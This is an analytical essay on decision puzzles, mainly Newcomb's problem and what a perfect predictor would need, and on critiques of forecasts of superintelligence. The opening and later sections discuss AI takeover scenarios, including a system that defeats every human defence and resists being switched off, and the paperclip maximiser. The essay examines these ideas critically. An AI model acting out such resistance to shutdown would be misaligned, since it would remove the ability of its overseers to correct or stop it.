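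Statistics from weak AI systems can't show that a stronger one will behave well. Someone who has watched 100 weak systems behave well can be 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 100 such systems would misbehave, because if the rate were 3%, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing 100 well-behaved systems in a row. But this calculation assumes that the next system is of the same kind as the first 100, and Bostrom's examples give reason to doubt that.

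Evidence from weaker systems still has some value despite this objection. Tests on the ground find many of a probe's faults, even if they miss some. How much tests of AI miss depends partly on how suddenly machines become dangerous. If a single system went from harmless to unstoppable in a week, people would have little to learn from. If there were many machines and they improved slowly, failures would probably get worse gradually, and people might survive several bad ones first. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that even if progress is slow, some system will be the first that could kill everyone. But people who had studied a nearly identical system the month before would be much better prepared for it than people who had only studied chatbots. In his claim about GPT-4, Barnett likewise accepted that methods that work on it might fail on a superintelligence, and argued only that people should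 be more hopeful than before.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't need a superintelligence in the full sense either. Their conclusion requires only a system that can defeat every defence people have at the time, including attempts to switch it off. That system might be bad at writing novels and no better at ethics than the average student. An author who assumes this system instead of one that surpasses us at everything still has to say which defences it faces and how it gets past them.

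## Whether a perfect predictor is possible, and whether the puzzles need one

Authors can also weaken the premise of a decision puzzle. In Newcomb's problem, where a player takes either box B alone or both boxes, the obvious change is to make Omega, the predictor, less accurate. LessWrong readers did this in 2012 in reply to a post called *Is Omega Impossible?*, whose author suspected that the idea of an infallible predictor contains a hidden contradiction. Someone who assumes that 2 + 2 = 5 can prove anything, and the author worried that people who reason about an infallible Omega are unknowingly in the same position.

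Several readers answered that Omega only has to be right slightly more than half the time. The author accepted this, but asked why anyone would use a being with powers unknown in our universe when a human conjuror would be enough.

### How accurate Omega has to be

Suppose Omega is right with probability *p*, whichever choice you make. If you take only box B, you get its $1 million when Omega is right. If you take both, you get the $1,000 in box A for certain, plus the million when Omega is wrong. Your average winnings are:

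$$\text{box B alone: } 1{,}000{,}000\,p \qquad\qquad \text{both boxes: } 1{,}000 + 1{,}000{,}000\,(1-p)$$

These are equal when *p* is 0.5005, and above that, box B alone is worth more.

| Omega's accuracy | Box B alone | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 50.05% | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 60% | $600,000 | $401,000 |
| 75% | $750,000 | $251,000 |
| 99% | $990,000 | $11,000 |

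This comparison follows evidential decision theory, under which the best act is the one you would be happiest to learn you had picked. Your choice therefore counts as evidence about what is in the box.

The threshold depends only on the prizes. If box A holds *r* and box B may hold *R*, Omega's accuracy has to be above ½(1 + *r*/*R*). If *r* is $1,000 and *R* is $1,200, Omega has to be right more than 11 times in 12. One reader of the post was fairly sure that Yudkowsky would take only one box if an ordinary person made the offer with the usual prizes, but not if the boxes held $1,200 and $1,000.

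The calculation also assumes that each extra dollar is worth as much to you as the last. Someone who needs $1,000 by tonight could sensibly take both boxes from an Omega that is right 60% of the time, because taking only box B would leave them with nothing 40% of the time.

Omega may also be better at recognising one kind of player than the other. Let *a* be the chance that it is right about someone who takes box B alone, and *b* the chance that it is right about someone who takes both. Box B alone is then worth 1,000,000*a*, and both boxes are worth 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − *b*). So evidential reasoning favours box B alone when

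$$a + b > 1.001$$

A predictor can therefore have an excellent record and still give you no reason to leave box A behind. Suppose 99 in 100 players take both boxes, and Omega leaves box B empty for everyone without looking at them. It is right 99% of the time, but *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, so they add up to only 1, and anyone who leaves box A behind gets nothing. A forecaster in a desert can achieve the same kind of record by predicting dry weather every day. To learn anything from Omega's record, you need to know how often it was right about each kind of player.

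### Why causal reasoning ignores the accuracy

A causal decision theorist holds that your choice can't change what is in box B. If *q* is the chance that the box is full when you walk in, taking box B alone has an expected value of $1,000,000*q*, and taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever *q* is. That difference doesn't depend on Omega's accuracy, so raising the accuracy from 60% to 99.99% doesn't weaken the case for taking both. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, 31% favoured both boxes and 21% favoured one, while nearly half gave some other answer.

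People disagree about whether the causal argument still works when *p* is exactly 1. An infallible Omega rules out two of the four outcomes, since nobody can take both boxes and find the million, or take box B alone and find it empty. One-boxers object that the causal argument still depends on comparisons with these impossible outcomes. Two-boxers can reply that the same is true of every choice in a deterministic world, where only one act was ever going to occur and we still have to compare it with the others. A few people think that perfect accuracy would be possible only if the choice caused the box's contents backward in time. In that case, causal reasoning recommends taking box B alone.

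One reader of the post thought a limit argument could settle the case of a perfect predictor. On this argument, taking only box B is better at every accuracy from just above 50% up to 100%, so it must also be better at 100%. This only persuades people who already accept evidential reasoning. A causal reasoner takes both boxes at every accuracy below 100%, and can use the same argument to defend taking both at 100%.

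Causal reasoning looks worst in a case with no predictor. Suppose someone runs two exact copies of a program whose only goal is to get money for itself. The copies sit in identical rooms, and neither uses any randomness. Each can either send the other $1 million or keep $1,000 for itself. Neither copy can affect what the other does, so by causal reasoning, each should keep the $1,000. But the two are bound to do the same thing, so either both get $1,000 or both get $1 million. A causal theorist has to say that the copies choose well by keeping the $1,000, even though each would have received $1 million if both had sent the money. Many people who are unsure about Omega feel confident that the copies should send it.

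### Where the accuracy comes from

How Omega makes its predictions can matter as much as how often they are right. Suppose it asks people what they are going to do and believes them. Some people are honest, so it will do better than chance. But the best plan against this Omega is to promise to take box B alone and then take both. An evidential reasoner can agree, because she already knows what she told Omega, and her later choice gives her no further evidence about what is in the box.

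A reader of *Is Omega Impossible?* said he could probably predict from Yudkowsky's published writings that Yudkowsky would take only box B from Omega. Someone replied that if Yudkowsky knew the prediction rested on those writings, he could safely take both boxes. The first reader objected that Omega must also rely on evidence, so the reply would apply to Omega too. The other person then asked whether the predictor's model of you is so similar to you that its decision always matches yours, a question that applies to any predictor. If you changed your mind, a complete simulation's decision would change too, but a prediction based on your old essays would stay the same.

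If Omega simulates you in enough detail, you may not be able to tell whether you are the real player or the simulation. If you are the simulation, taking only box B causes Omega to put $1 million in the real player's box. If you are the real player, leaving box A costs you $1,000. Even a causal reasoner should therefore take only box B if he wants the real player to be rich and thinks there is more than a 1 in 1,001 chance that he is the simulation. This argument only works if a simulation would have experiences like yours, and it doesn't apply if Omega predicts well from a rougher model.

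Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb’s paradox*, turned the question of what Omega knows into a formula. In his version, Omega has all the information you have about yourself and perhaps more. It works out the probability that you will take box B alone, and then fills the box with that probability. Let *m* be your own probability that you will take box B alone. Let σ² be the variance of Omega's probability as you see it, which measures how far you expect Omega's extra information to move its estimate away from yours. You should expect more money from box B alone if

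$$\frac{r}{R} \le \frac{\sigma^2}{m(1-m)}$$

At the usual prizes, the left side is 0.001. Suppose you think you are equally likely to take one box or both, so *m* is 0.5. If you expect Omega to know a little more than you do and to put the probability at either 40% or 60%, then σ² is 0.01 and the right side is 0.04, which is 40 times what you need to justify leaving box A. If you expect Omega to put it at either 49% or 51%, the right side is only 0.0004, and you should take both. If Omega knows nothing about you that you don't know yourself, σ² is zero and you should again take both. Yudkowsky is in the same position as this Omega when dealing with someone who has only read his essays.

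The right side also equals *a* + *b* − 1, so Hoang's condition is the same as the earlier one about the two accuracies, but he also explains what produces them. He points out that someone who is certain what she will do can't make the comparison. If she gives taking both boxes a probability of zero, she can't calculate what to expect given that she takes both, because that would mean dividing by zero.

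The LessWrong poster would take only box B for another reason. He thought Omega was probably a con man. A hundred correct predictions are strong evidence against lucky guessing but no evidence against cheating. Conjurors make a signed card turn up in a sealed envelope by pushing it through a slit the audience can't see, and a being that seems to predict choices could put the money in or take it out after you have chosen. Your choice would then cause the contents of the box, so causal reasoning would also recommend taking B alone.

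In *The Unpredictability of Some Human Choices*, Schlesinger (1977) went further and held that no evidence could ever establish such a predictor's skill. But readers of a thought experiment don't have to infer Omega's honesty from its record, because the author can stipulate it.

### Players who toss a coin

If a player decides by flipping a fair coin, Omega will be wrong half the time, however intelligent it is, unless it can predict the coin. Some critics rightly conclude that no predictor can be guaranteed to do better than chance against every player. But Newcomb's problem only needs an Omega that is good at predicting people who think about the boxes and then choose.

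Under Nozick's rule against choosing at random, Omega leaves box B empty for a player who tosses a coin. That player wins either nothing or $1,000, for an average of $500. Omega could instead fill box B in proportion to the chance that the player will take only that box. A coin-tosser would then find $500,000 there and average $500,500 in total, but someone certain to take only box B would get the full million. Tossing a coin is a bad idea under either rule, but neither rule settles whether players who don't toss one should take one box or both.

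### Doing the opposite of the prediction

If you decide by tossing a coin, your choice is as unpredictable as the coin. If you can work out what Omega has predicted, you can prove it wrong every time by choosing the other option.

To prove this, suppose that Omega is a program that takes a complete description of a player and answers either "one" or "both". Now write a player called Contrary, which contains a copy of Omega's program and a description of itself. (This is possible because a program can be written to reproduce its own code.) Contrary runs Omega on its own description. If the answer is "one", Contrary takes both boxes, and if the answer is "both", it takes box B alone. Either answer is wrong, and if Omega never answers, it has made no prediction. So no program can correctly predict every player, because a player that can run the program can do the opposite of what it predicts.

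Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, had made a similar argument about people. He began with forecasts that defeat themselves. An insurer who refuses to cover a driver with a terrible record reveals that it expects another crash, and the driver may then take more care and prove it wrong. The insurer could avoid this by keeping its forecast secret. Scriven then considered a person who wants above all to falsify any prediction about her, knows everything the predictor knows, and has the time and ability to work out what follows from it. If the predictor's information implied that she would take only box B, she would see this and take both boxes. The information must therefore imply either something false or nothing at all about her choice. Secrecy wouldn't help here, because the predictor couldn't derive a true prediction in the first place.

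He didn't think this refuted determinism, because the person's choice has causes and someone could explain it afterwards. He compared his result to Gödel's theorem, which shows that certain mathematical systems always leave some statement unprovable, however much you strengthen them. Learning more about a person makes some new predictions possible, but she can use the same knowledge to defeat other predictions.

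An outsider watching the two of them could still predict what she does, provided she isn't also trying to defeat the outsider. Scriven noted that the number of predictors she can be sure of proving wrong is one fewer than the number of options she has. With two options, she can defeat one predictor, but if a second predictor disagrees with the first, one of them will be right.

Reversing his prediction, a remedy people often suggest, does not help the predictor. Lewis and Richardson explained why in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966). He can reverse it as many times as he likes, but if he ever arrives at a final prediction, the person he is predicting will discover and violate it.

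They had a better objection of their own. Scriven's argument needs both people to finish their calculations. If the predictor can't finish, his failure shows only that he wasn't a good enough predictor, and if the player can't finish, she never finds out what to avoid. But to predict her, he must work through her calculation, which is itself an attempt to reproduce his.

Suppose the predictor can carry out a billion steps and the player can carry out a million. The player runs out before she reaches an answer and chooses in some other way, perhaps by habit. The predictor has enough steps left to foresee this, so he predicts her correctly. If the numbers are reversed, he runs out first and has to guess. Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to believe that both could ever have enough steps to work out what the other would do. For any predictor, there is a possible player who can defeat him, and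 for any player, there is a possible predictor who can predict her. It doesn't follow that a single player could defeat every possible predictor, which is what Scriven wanted to show.

Giving the player unlimited time to calculate wouldn't help, because the predictor could then have unlimited time too, and neither would ever stop.

Newcomb's problem survives this because the player can't do what Contrary does. Box B is opaque, so she can't see the prediction, and she can't work it out herself because Omega can calculate far more than she can. Omega's superior intellect matters here only in comparison with the player's, and an ordinary computer might have the same advantage over a person with a pencil and ten minutes. If box B were transparent, she could decide to take both boxes if she saw the million and box B alone if she saw nothing, and Omega would be wrong about her whatever it put there.

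Scriven's player also has an unusual goal, which is always to do the opposite of what Omega predicts. If Omega predicted that she would take one box, she takes both and gets $1,001,000. If it predicted that she would take both, she has to take only box B, which is empty, and give up the $1,000 that most players would rather have.

### Predictors inside the world they predict

Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, proved a limit on prediction that holds even if nobody wants the prediction to fail. In a deterministic universe where different states never merge into the same one, a computer answers a yes-or-no question at eleven o'clock about how things will be at noon. H is the set of noon states that follow from all the possible eleven o'clock states in which the computer shows "yes". If the question is whether the universe will be outside H at noon, either answer is wrong. If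 the computer shows "yes", the universe will be in H, and if it shows "no", the universe will be outside H, because states never merge.

If the computer shows "yes", the universe will be in H, so the right answer was "no". If it shows "no", the universe will be outside H, so the right answer was "yes". The computer will be wrong no matter how fast it is or how long it runs, even if someone puts the correct answer in its program. So no device can predict everything about the universe it belongs to. Wolpert concluded that Laplace was wrong, in a limited sense, to think that enough knowledge of the present would make the future certain. This limit doesn't apply to an intelligence that watches the universe from outside, which is how many readers picture Laplace's.

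The result doesn't rule out Omega either. Wolpert also proved that for any single question with more than one possible answer, some device gets it right, and Omega only has to answer one question about you. But his definition counts a device that gets the right answer by accident, and his proof doesn't show that anyone could build one. It shows only that the impossibility of predicting everything is no reason to think your choice of boxes can't be predicted.

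Two predictors can't both be infallible about each other if setting up one leaves you free to set up the other however you like. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, gives the example of Bob and Alice, who each have to answer a yes-or-no question about the other. Bob's question is whether Alice is answering "yes", and Alice's is whether Bob is not answering "yes". If Bob says "yes" and is right, Alice is also saying "yes", which makes her wrong. If Bob says "no" and is right, Alice is saying "no", and she is wrong again. So an author who puts two Omegas in a story can't stipulate that each always predicts the other.

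Physics also limits prediction. Some writers on AI use chaos theory to argue that even a superintelligence with unlimited computing power would be far from omniscient. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day, measuring the system 1,000 times more precisely adds only about ten days of useful forecasts, and measuring it a million times more precisely adds about twenty. Weather forecasts are of little use after about ten days, when the average for the time of year is a better guide. Measurements can't keep improving forever, because quantum physics limits their precision.

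Brains may be chaotic too. Individual neurons sometimes behave chaotically, though nobody knows how much this affects a person's behavior. If it has a large effect, a superintelligence would find it harder to manipulate people by predicting exactly how they would react.

A common reply is that intelligent agents often don't need to predict a chaotic system, because they can steer it or prepare for whatever it does. Good pinball players keep the ball where they can control it with the flippers, and people who can't forecast next month's rain still build roofs. This reply works better for a paperclip maximiser, which can keep correcting its course, than for Omega, which makes one prediction and leaves.

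But Omega's task is fairly easy, because a broad outcome can be predictable even when the details aren't. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on 14 July next year, but the day will almost certainly be warmer than 14 January. Similarly, a philosopher who has defended taking both boxes for thirty years will probably take both, whatever a few of her neurons do that morning. Chaos and quantum noise are good reasons to doubt that anyone could predict people with 100% accuracy, but they give little reason to doubt 60%, which is already far more than the evidential argument for taking one box needs.

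A program is easier to predict than a person. If a program uses no true randomness, anyone with a copy of it and of the input it will receive can run the copy and see what it does. *Perfect Predictor*, an entry on the AI alignment research site Alignment Forum, suggests thinking of Omega's players as programs like this. A fault in the machine or a hacker could still make the prediction wrong, but it would be close enough to perfect for most purposes.

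### Predictions about situations that never arise

Even where a perfect predictor is possible, assuming one can make it unclear what a story means. The standard example is Derek Parfit's hitchhiker. You are dying in a desert with no money on you. A driver stops, but he will take you to town only if he predicts that you will pay him $100 once you get there.

Once you are safely in town, paying the driver costs you $100 and gets you nothing, so causal reasoning favors keeping the money. Evidential reasoning does too, because you already know that the driver rescued you, and paying wouldn't be evidence of any further good news. But a driver who can foresee this will leave people who reason in either way to die in the desert, unless they can somehow bind themselves in advance to pay.

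Now suppose the driver is never wrong. Someone who would never pay never reaches town, so it is hard to say what the driver is predicting about her. If he is predicting what she would do in town, he has to consider a situation in which a perfect predictor judged that she would pay and she then didn't. That situation is contradictory, and anything follows from a contradiction, so you could prove both that she would pay in it and that she wouldn't.

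One solution, reported on the Alignment Forum, is to treat the driver as predicting a response to an input. If you give a chess program a position with ten white pawns, which no legal game can reach, it may still produce a move. Similarly, the driver can predict what she would do if she had all the experiences of arriving in town, whether or not she ever has them. Updateless decision theory avoids the problem because its agents already choose a plan for responding to every possible input.

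An author can also make the driver fallible. If the driver predicts correctly 99% of the time, people who never pay get a lift 1 time in 100, and they can refuse to pay in town without contradiction. Suppose you value your life at $1 million. Someone who pays can expect 0.99 × $999,900, or about $990,000, while someone who doesn't can expect $10,000. Being a person who pays is still much better, though it is still hard to find a reason to pay once you have arrived.

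### An Omega that punishes a rule

Other puzzles are clear enough but don't prove much. In one, a mind-reading Omega punishes people for following causal decision theory, but an author could write the same story about any other decision theory.

Hoang constructed a version of Omega that works against every player. It shows you several closed boxes and lets you take one. Omega knows how likely you think you are to choose each box, and it puts the prize in one that you think you are no more likely to choose than if you picked at random. With ten boxes, there is always one that you think you are at most 10% likely to take. So if you know how Omega works, you must expect at least a 90% chance of picking wrongly, even though you know exactly where the prize is. Hutter's ideal agent AIXI avoids this problem only because its framework assumes that nothing in the world can inspect the agent and use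 what it finds.

No decision rule wins Hoang's game reliably, so losing it isn't a reason to prefer one rule to another. In Newcomb's problem, some players do get rich, and someone who leaves box A behind because she dislikes transparent boxes gets the same million as an evidential reasoner. Two-boxers who call that choice irrational need to argue for this, because Omega's behaviour doesn't show it.

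### Putting an ordinary person in Omega's place

A useful test for decision puzzles like these is to replace the superintelligence with an ordinary agent and see whether the problem remains. Newcomb's problem remains even if the predictor is a psychologist who is right about only 65% of one-boxers and 65% of two-boxers. By evidential reasoning, box B alone is then worth $650,000 and both boxes are worth $351,000, while by causal reasoning taking both is still $1,000 better. Hoang suggests that a lecturer who has set the puzzle to many generations of students might become remarkably good at predicting current students' answers.

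Some everyday choices have the same structure as these puzzles but involve no predictor. One vote hardly ever decides an election, so a person who thinks only of her own convenience may see no reason to vote. But if people like her tend to decide as she does, her voting is evidence that they will vote too. Evidential reasoning may then favor voting while causal reasoning favors staying at home.

Parfit's hitchhiker also passes, because the driver only has to be good at spotting strangers who won't keep their word. The puzzle about a mind-reader who punishes causal reasoners fails, because if we replace the mind-reader with an eccentric millionaire, he is just bribing people to give up a theory. A large enough bribe may be a good reason to stop following a theory, but it is no reason to think the theory false.

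The dispute about what to do when *p* is exactly 1 also does not arise, since no ordinary person is infallible. It may still interest people who wonder what choice means in a deterministic world. But someone who finds it baffling can set it aside, and will still have to decide what to do about the psychologist.

The test is for puzzles about what to choose, so it doesn't apply to the proof about Contrary. That proof assumes a perfect predictor in order to show that there can't be one. If the predictor were fallible, there would be nothing to prove.

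Omega is still useful even when a puzzle works with a fallible predictor. It discourages readers from trying to bluff, and a predictor that is always right is simpler to reason about than one that is right 65% of the time. But an author who starts with the psychologist avoids a long argument about whether Omega could exist. The author can also more easily question a reader who would take both boxes from the psychologist but only one from Omega, by asking how accurate the psychologist would have to be before the reader changed his mind, and why he would change it at that level of accuracy.

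## From "if superintelligence" to "when superintelligence"

Nobody expects Omega to land, so readers of Newcomb's problem can just suppose that it has and decide which boxes to take. The paperclip maximiser is different, because many people who write about it also believe that someone will build a superintelligence, perhaps soon. Critics say that these writers went from supposing this to believing it without an argument. If so, they have replaced a conditional claim with a forecast, which needs evidence that a thought experiment can't provide.

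### How the "if" disappears

One of the clearest versions of this charge is about nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of molecules. In the early 2000s some people expected it to produce machines that read thoughts, or even to end ageing, and ethicists began to ask who should have access to such technologies. *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) describes a kind of sentence that kept appearing in these debates. It begins by suggesting a merely possible technology and goes on to a consequence that demands attention now, by which point the technology seems inevitable.

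Nordmann used the phrase "foreshortening the conditional" for starting from a hypothetical and ending up taking it for granted. He thought it legitimate to say that if we could ever stop people ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment is murder. But he saw people move from this to the claim that anyone who doubts that research can soon deliver immortality is complicit in murder. That claim assumes the research would succeed, which is what the doubter questions. Someone does the same with AI if they start with what a superintelligence would do to us and end by accusing people who doubt that it is coming of gambling with everyone's lives.

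Nordmann also looked at what people offer in place of the missing argument. One newspaper article predicted that in 30 years we would routinely use brain implants, and assured readers that this was not far-fetched because the other scenarios under discussion were wilder.

Another example came from the minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed patients spell out words by concentrating. In 2002 patients could send 2 bits a minute, and four years later they could send 40, or about five letters. According to the minutes, the devices might match natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. But two measurements aren't enough to show whether growth is linear or exponential. If the devices gain 9.5 bits a minute every year, patients in 2020 will manage about 22 letters a minute. If the speed multiplies by 20 every four years, they will manage about 180,000. More fundamentally,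 Nordmann doubted that getting better at spelling by concentration is a step towards transmitting thoughts at all, in which case there was no trend to continue.

Nordmann's third example was Bostrom's claim that any picture of the world in 2050 without human-level AI makes "a big assumption that could well turn out to be false", and that we should therefore consider the alternative. Nordmann thought this reversed the burden of proof, since it asks sceptics to show that something won't happen. This was a little unfair, because Bostrom asked only that people consider the possibility. Still, "could well" is a claim about probability, and uncertainty about the future doesn't by itself support it.

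Nordmann also warned against confusing what the laws of nature allow with what people can build. No known law makes human intelligence the upper limit, which is a good reason to accept a superintelligence in a thought experiment but a much weaker reason to expect one.

For contrast, he took a conditional that he thought people had handled properly: if global warming continues, the sea will submerge the Netherlands. People asked whether the warming was real and what might stop it, instead of working out an ethics of life under water. Those were questions about the past and present that they could investigate. On this model, a person who hears "if someone builds a superintelligence, it will destroy us" should ask what is happening now that might lead to one.

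Nordmann's other main complaint was that ethical concern is scarce and that people shouldn't waste it on incredible futures. Defenders of speculation reply that an unlikely outcome can deserve attention if it would be bad enough, and that waiting until a technology is certain would leave scientists without guidance while they develop it. They also think that how speculative a question is matters less than how much good comes of thinking about it. This answers the complaint about scarcity well, but it doesn't help anyone who has dropped the "if", because you can't tell how much good the thinking will do without some idea of how likely the outcome is. Nordmann still wanted ethicists to engage with new technology. In *Mind the gap revisited*, Nordmann and Rip (2009) wrote that it is important to consider the ethics of nanotechnology, and equally important that the results don't end up as speculative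 ethics.

### Fences for a Tyrannosaurus

In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport criticizes an interview that Yudkowsky had just given about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Newport, Yudkowsky never explained how people would succeed in building a superintelligence, and went straight to why it would be bad news. Newport imagines someone giving an hour-long talk at a bioethics conference on the best fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus. The audience would interrupt to ask why the speaker is so sure that we will soon be able to clone one.

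Newport thinks that for years people in Yudkowsky's circles asked what would happen if there were a superintelligence, and that after OpenAI released ChatGPT they began to ask what would happen when there was one. He says that almost all of them, when pressed, fall back on what is in effect Good's intelligence explosion, which begins once we have made an AI slightly smarter than ourselves. He calls this a sleight of hand because it leaves out how to make that first AI.

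An argument's absence from an interview is weak evidence that it doesn't exist, since people leave out a great deal when they speak. The speaker at the conference might also be right about the fences, because how hard a Tyrannosaurus can push doesn't depend on whether anyone will clone one. The audience has a good reason to interrupt only if the speaker wants them to do something, such as pay for a fence, or says the animal is coming. Yudkowsky does say such things about superintelligence, so Newport's question is fair.

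The fullest answer appeared in a comment under Newport's essay, by someone another reader addresses as Steven. He describes himself as a superintelligence safety researcher who is sceptical of large language models. He agrees with Newport that such models won't lead to superintelligence and that it won't arrive within five years, but he asks which of three things Newport believes. If Newport thinks superintelligence is impossible, Steven wants him to say so and defend it. If Newport thinks it is possible but almost certainly more than 20 years away, Steven thinks he is overconfident, because whole new approaches to AI can appear in 20 years. And if Newport thinks it might arrive in that time, Steven says people should be planning for it, as they plan for retirement.

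Steven also rewrites the story so that tens of thousands of experts are spending billions of dollars on cloning a Tyrannosaurus, the optimists expect one in 5 years and the sceptics in 15, and some of the field's founders warn that it might kill everyone. A talk about fences would then be sensible. When another reader objects that there is no proof superintelligence will happen, he answers that there is no proof a heater next to the curtains will start a fire, but you should still move the heater.

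He is right that planning doesn't require proof, but it does require some reason to think the outcome plausible. He offers one that avoids the sleight of hand. Human brains use physical processes to do things far beyond the abilities of today's language models. If researchers discovered the brain's algorithms, they could run many copies of them on faster chips. He thinks that would be superintelligence, even if no machine improved itself.

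A later commenter challenged this argument by pointing out that, because the brain is physical, reading minds or uploading a person to a computer should also be possible in principle, yet nobody seems close to doing either. As in Nordmann's distinction, the existence of brains shows that intelligence like ours is physically possible, but not how long people will take to work out how to create it. The commenter also noted that predictions about self-driving cars and fusion power have often been wrong.

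Steven estimates a 50% chance of superintelligence within 20 years, and he thinks reasonable people could say 20% or 80%. He presents these numbers as guesses. That is better than silently assuming superintelligence will arrive, because someone who says 50% still allows that it may not.

### The politics of inevitability

Other critics ask who benefits when "if" becomes "when". In his December 2025 essay for Noema magazine, *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O’Sullivan calls this shift a "manufacture of inevitability". He argues that executives warn of a dangerous superintelligence while racing to build one. In his view, the warning makes them look indispensable and draws attention away from the harm AI already does, for example to warehouse workers whose every movement it directs.

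Some of his evidence is historical. Since the middle of the twentieth century, he says, people have been promising human-level AI in a couple of decades, and the date keeps moving. Good's forecast of an ultraintelligent machine before 2000 fits the pattern. This record is relevant to how likely superintelligence is, but less than it may seem. Laplace's rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened puts the chance of success on the next try at 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* failures. If three successive 20-year forecasts have failed, that gives 1 in 5 for the next 20 years. The rule is crude, and it treats every period alike, although far more people and money go into AI now than in 1965. But it shows that a bad record can justify distrusting confident forecasters and still leave a chance worth worrying about.

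The rest of his historical evidence concerns money. Microsoft invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and donors in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, paid for much research on AI risk. O'Sullivan infers that the idea spread because it had rich backers, not because experts agreed. That may be true, but it doesn't tell us whether the idea is right. A financial interest in a claim is a reason to check it independently, not a reason to conclude that it is false. O'Sullivan is guessing at motives when he calls one company's safety work "theatre" or says that the whole business is really about profit, and his guesses have no bearing on what people will be able to build.

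One of his points even counts against him. He says the prophecy is self-fulfilling, because it draws money and talented researchers to whatever it predicts. If so, the companies have made superintelligence more likely, and the forecast is better founded than it was. Nordmann had seen the same thing with Moore's law, the forecast that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling, which the computer industry used as a timetable.

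O'Sullivan argues that workers should have a say in how software manages them, and that citizens should decide whether the police use AI to predict crime, whether or not a superintelligence ever arrives. He also concedes that abstract work on imaginary machines clarified questions about control that later proved useful.

*How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) offers better evidence of lost attention. In 2023 the White House negotiated voluntary commitments with AI companies that applied only to future models more powerful than any then in use, so they did not cover the systems companies were already selling. O'Shaughnessy argued that this could happen easily because officials are used to judging uncertain threats, such as whether China will invade Taiwan, but are much less able to judge claims about a new technology.

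*Insidious Imaginaries* (Grba, 2025) applies Newport's complaint to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, arguing that Bostrom describes how a superintelligent program might take over the world without explaining how one would come to exist. This is too strong, because Bostrom devotes a chapter to how quickly machine intelligence might grow and gives detailed reasons for expecting rapid growth. Those reasons may be poor, but a critic has to answer them.

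Much of Grba's paper is invective. He writes of infantile fantasies and intellectual charlatanism, and brings up the fraud conviction of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who supported effective altruism. His two objections to the forecasts are useful despite this. Researchers have no agreed measure of intelligence with which to judge how close a machine is to ours. And because the arrival of superintelligence would be a unique event, nobody can check a forecaster's record on similar ones. Both objections are reasons to give any estimate a wide range.

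### What the thought experiment contributes

The overall risk is the chance that a superintelligence arrives, multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if one does. A thought experiment such as the paperclip story, together with the argument behind it, can support only the second number. Suppose, for illustration, it persuades you to put that number at 50%. Nobody has measured either probability.

| Chance of superintelligence | Chance of catastrophe if it arrives | Contribution to overall risk |
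|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 2.5% |
| 20% | 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 50% | 40% |

Someone who drops the "if" treats the first column as 100% and reports a risk of 50%. If the true figure in that column is 5%, they have overstated the risk by a factor of 20. A better thought experiment can't correct this. Even one that convinced you catastrophe was certain once a superintelligence arrived would only double each figure in the last column, whereas going from 5% to 80% in the first column multiplies the risk by 16.

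You can multiply the chance that superintelligence arrives by the chance of catastrophe if it does only when both numbers refer to the same kind of AI. Suppose you are 80% sure that someone will build an AI slightly better than human experts at most jobs, and you think an AI that could defeat every defence we have would bring a 50% chance of catastrophe. If only a quarter of the futures that contain the first AI also contain the second, the second has a 20% chance of arriving and adds 10 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, not 40. The weaker AI needs a separate estimate. Mismatched dates cause the same problem. A 50% chance that superintelligence arrives within 20 years is a very different forecast from a 50% chance that it ever arrives, but people often quote one in support of the other.

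Writing on Econlib in 2014, the economist Bryan Caplan observed that making a contingency plan takes about the same effort however likely the contingency is, while the benefit depends heavily on the likelihood. If someone asks where you would buy steaks if you could shop only at stores whose names begin with Q, it is sensible not to bother answering. But Caplan added that people also use hypotheticals to clarify a question. Newcomb's problem is useful in that way, so nobody has to estimate the chance of meeting Omega. Because a warning about superintelligence is supposed to help people plan, it does require an estimate of how likely superintelligence is.

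Even a small chance of superintelligence can justify a precaution. Suppose superintelligence would bring a 50% risk of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion, and a $1 billion precaution would cut that risk by a tenth. For someone who thinks superintelligence has a 5% chance, the overall risk of catastrophe is 2.5%, and the precaution is worth $25 billion on average. For someone who thinks it has an 80% chance, the overall risk is 40%, and the precaution is worth $400 billion. Both should pay for it, as should anyone who puts the chance of superintelligence above 0.2%. But if the precaution cost $100 billion, the two would disagree about whether to pay, and they would have to return to the evidence about how likely superintelligence is.

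Real precautions have other drawbacks that are harder to measure. O'Shaughnessy worried that requiring companies to get a licence before training an advanced model would make it hard for small firms and open-source projects to compete. He also worried that a belief in imminent superintelligence could push the United States into harsher measures against China, raising the risk of a conflict unrelated to superintelligence.

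Authors can also abuse this arithmetic. If they can make the catastrophe as large as they like, say by counting trillions of people who might live in the distant future, then any chance above zero justifies any expense, and the evidence no longer matters. Grba objects to this reasoning. Steven doesn't rely on it, and instead compares the chance of superintelligence to the ordinary risks that people insure against.

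### An argument for the antecedent

So the first number needs support of its own. The best-known philosophical attempt to provide it is by David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), who built on Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine as intelligent as people, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the cleverest human as the cleverest human is beyond a mouse. His argument runs:

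1. There will be AI before long, unless something prevents it.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, unless something prevents it.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after, unless something prevents it.
4. There will therefore be AI++ before too long, unless something prevents it.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades or years. Disasters or a lack of interest in building superintelligent machines, among other things, might prevent this outcome. Replying to 26 commentaries on his paper, Chalmers (2012) restated his conclusion that superintelligent systems will exist within centuries unless specific conditions prevent them.

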